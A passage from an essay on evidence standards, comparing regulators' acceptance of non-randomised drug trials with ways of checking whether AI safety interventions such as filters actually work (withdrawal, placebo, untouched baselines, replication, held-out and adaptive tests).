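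Effects were larger where the FDA wanted no further trial, with a pooled odds ratio of 6.30, compared with 2.46 where it did want one. But Razavi and colleagues found no clear threshold, and most of the effects weren't very large. Only 12 of the 68 products had a risk ratio of 5 or more, and nine reached 10. This is partly because a treatment can't multiply the success rate by five if 30% of patients already do well without it.

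The baselines were also weak. Nearly all of the 68 studies had a single group of patients, so the comparison had to come from outside the study. FDA documents gave explicit control figures for only 10 of the 36 drugs, and for most of the others Razavi and colleagues had to find figures in published papers or treatment guidelines. An odds ratio of 6 against such a baseline is much less secure than the same ratio from a trial with its own control group. Djulbegovic, Glasziou and colleagues (2018), in *Larger effect sizes in nonrandomized studies are associated with higher rates*, had already found a link between effect size and approval at the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

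In *When are randomized trials unnecessary?*, Djulbegovic and colleagues then searched for a threshold in 134 approvals from both agencies. They used signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is real. A lower threshold catches more real signals but raises more false alarms. They concluded that non-randomised evidence seems to be accepted as reliable once the new treatment differs from the historical control by at least a factor of ten.

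This describes what regulators found convincing, not how often they were right, so it doesn't independently support the tenfold rule. To test the rule, researchers would have to find out how many of the approved treatments later proved to work. In the FDA data, the average odds ratio for products that needed no further trial was about 9, so a factor of ten is close to the average for those products and can't have been a minimum. Djulbegovic and colleagues themselves call for more research on the threshold.

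Signal detection theory is another reason to doubt that one threshold suits every case. The best threshold depends on how common real signals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, which are much the same quantities as in the expected-loss rule. For example, a regulator should demand stronger evidence for a drug that would replace an existing cure than for one meant for patients who have no other option.

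Regulators' current policies allow that kind of judgement. The EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) covers trials in which every patient receives the new drug. The draft version, quoted in Lange's *Health technology assessment perspective* (2023), required the company to justify why such a trial "can provide clear pivotal evidence of efficacy". Lange's slides also list a comparison with standard care as mandatory in health technology assessment, which helps health systems decide what a drug is worth. A single-arm trial may therefore be enough for approval but not enough to show that the drug beats the alternatives.

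The US FDA announced in October 2026 that it would "reimagine" how it regulates treatments for rare diseases, to make reviews more flexible (Jensen 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). Flexibility makes most sense when there are too few patients for a trial, but with so few patients, a chance result can also look very large.

### Matching the check to the claim

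A check is useful only if it can catch an error that would make the decision wrong. The company in the example wants to dismiss its reviewers, so it needs to know how the model behaves in real use, which it can't learn from a control run inside the original test. The costs in the table are rough and assume that the intervention already exists.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
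| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing and restoring the intervention | A trend or a one-off change | Effects that persist after withdrawal; faults in measurement | Low for a software filter, high if people are exposed to harm |
| Placebo intervention | A benefit that any similar intervention would bring | Which feature of the real intervention matters | About one extra training run per seed |
| Untouched baseline measured at the same time | Trends and outside changes that affect everyone | Differences between the groups, unless assignment is random | Low for a copied model, high for a hospital programme |
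| Repetition by a second team | Coding errors, lucky runs and selective reporting | Faults that both teams share | Up to the cost of the original study |
| Held-out evaluation | An improvement limited to the original test | Whether the model recognises both tests | Days or weeks to design, little to run |
| Adaptive test | A defence that stops only known attacks | Attackers with more skill or patience | Expert time and computing power, again after each update |

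Withdrawal is the least familiar of these checks in AI safety, but it works well for safeguards such as filters and standing instructions, which a company can switch off and on in minutes. Suppose a company runs a filter for four randomly chosen weeks out of eight. If the filter does nothing, and one week doesn't affect the next, there is only a 1 in 70 chance that the four weeks with the fewest incidents will all be weeks with the filter on. Neither a steady downward trend nor a single coincidental change is likely to produce that pattern.

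Withdrawing an intervention to see whether its effect disappears doesn't work when the effect outlasts the intervention. Nurses who have used a checklist for a year won't forget it when managers take it away, so an infection rate that stays low could mean either that the checklist never mattered or that the nurses learned from it. A cure can't be withdrawn from a patient whose tumour has gone. Fine-tuning also changes a model lastingly, but the developer can go back to a copy saved before the training.

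Medical researchers use a variant called a randomised withdrawal trial. Everyone takes the drug at first, and researchers then randomly assign those who improve to continue or switch to a placebo. Patients spend less time without treatment, and anyone who gets worse can return to the drug. The result applies only to people who responded to the drug, so it will overstate how well the drug works for everyone else.

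A second team's replication is most useful when it changes part of the original test. If the team reuses the original grader, it will reproduce the grader's faults. Writing its own scenarios and grading them separately can expose those faults, but if the team finds a smaller effect, it won't immediately know which change was responsible. It can find out by also running the original test. AZUR-1 had the same problem because it both changed the hospitals and added independent reviewers. Its own doctors also judged the patients, so readers can see that the choice of reviewer explains part of the gap between its result and the earlier trial's, though the doctors' and reviewers' figures cover slightly different groups of patients.

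An untouched baseline is usually the best value for an AI developer, because running the old model alongside the new one costs little more than the computing. A hospital that wants such a baseline may have to persuade other hospitals to collect data without changing anything, which makes staggered introductions attractive. Finding out which component produced the effect requires an ablation in addition to any of these checks.

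### The objection to withholding a safeguard

Many of these designs leave some people without the intervention, at least for a time. If it seems to prevent nine deaths in ten, a doctor or manager may feel that a control group is indefensible. That objection is decisive for parachutes and for removing concentrated potassium chloride from wards. In both cases, the chance that the effect is an artefact is tiny and delay could kill, so the expected-loss rule also favours going without a control group.

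In less obvious cases, the objection holds only if the control group is missing a treatment that works, and the comparison is meant to find out whether it does. In the hormone therapy trial, the placebo group had less cardiovascular disease. Trials are usually justified by equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Powell and colleagues wait for relapses to restore that uncertainty before they assign anyone to surgery.

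Researchers can also reduce what the control group gives up. Leukaemia patients who didn't get imatinib in the randomised trials got the best established drugs rather than a placebo. An AI company can keep its reviewers in place for both versions of a model, so that most harmful attempts fail whichever version makes them.

AI developers can also copy a model and run the same scenarios on a copy with the safeguard and a copy without it, in a simulation where no customer depends on either. For most AI safeguards, this removes the ethical excuse for having no control. The method still carries some risk, as Anthropic's misconfigured security tests showed, so a copy without safeguards needs at least as much isolation as any other dangerous model.

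Copying helps less with behaviour in real use. A developer can show real tasks to an unprotected copy and record what it proposes to do without letting it act. This works well for single decisions, such as whether to send an email. In a long task, each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so the record soon stops matching what would have happened. The record also can't show how people respond, for example by rewording a request that was refused. To measure effects like these, the developer has to give some real users the version without the new safeguard, and the ethical objection applies to them as it does to patients.
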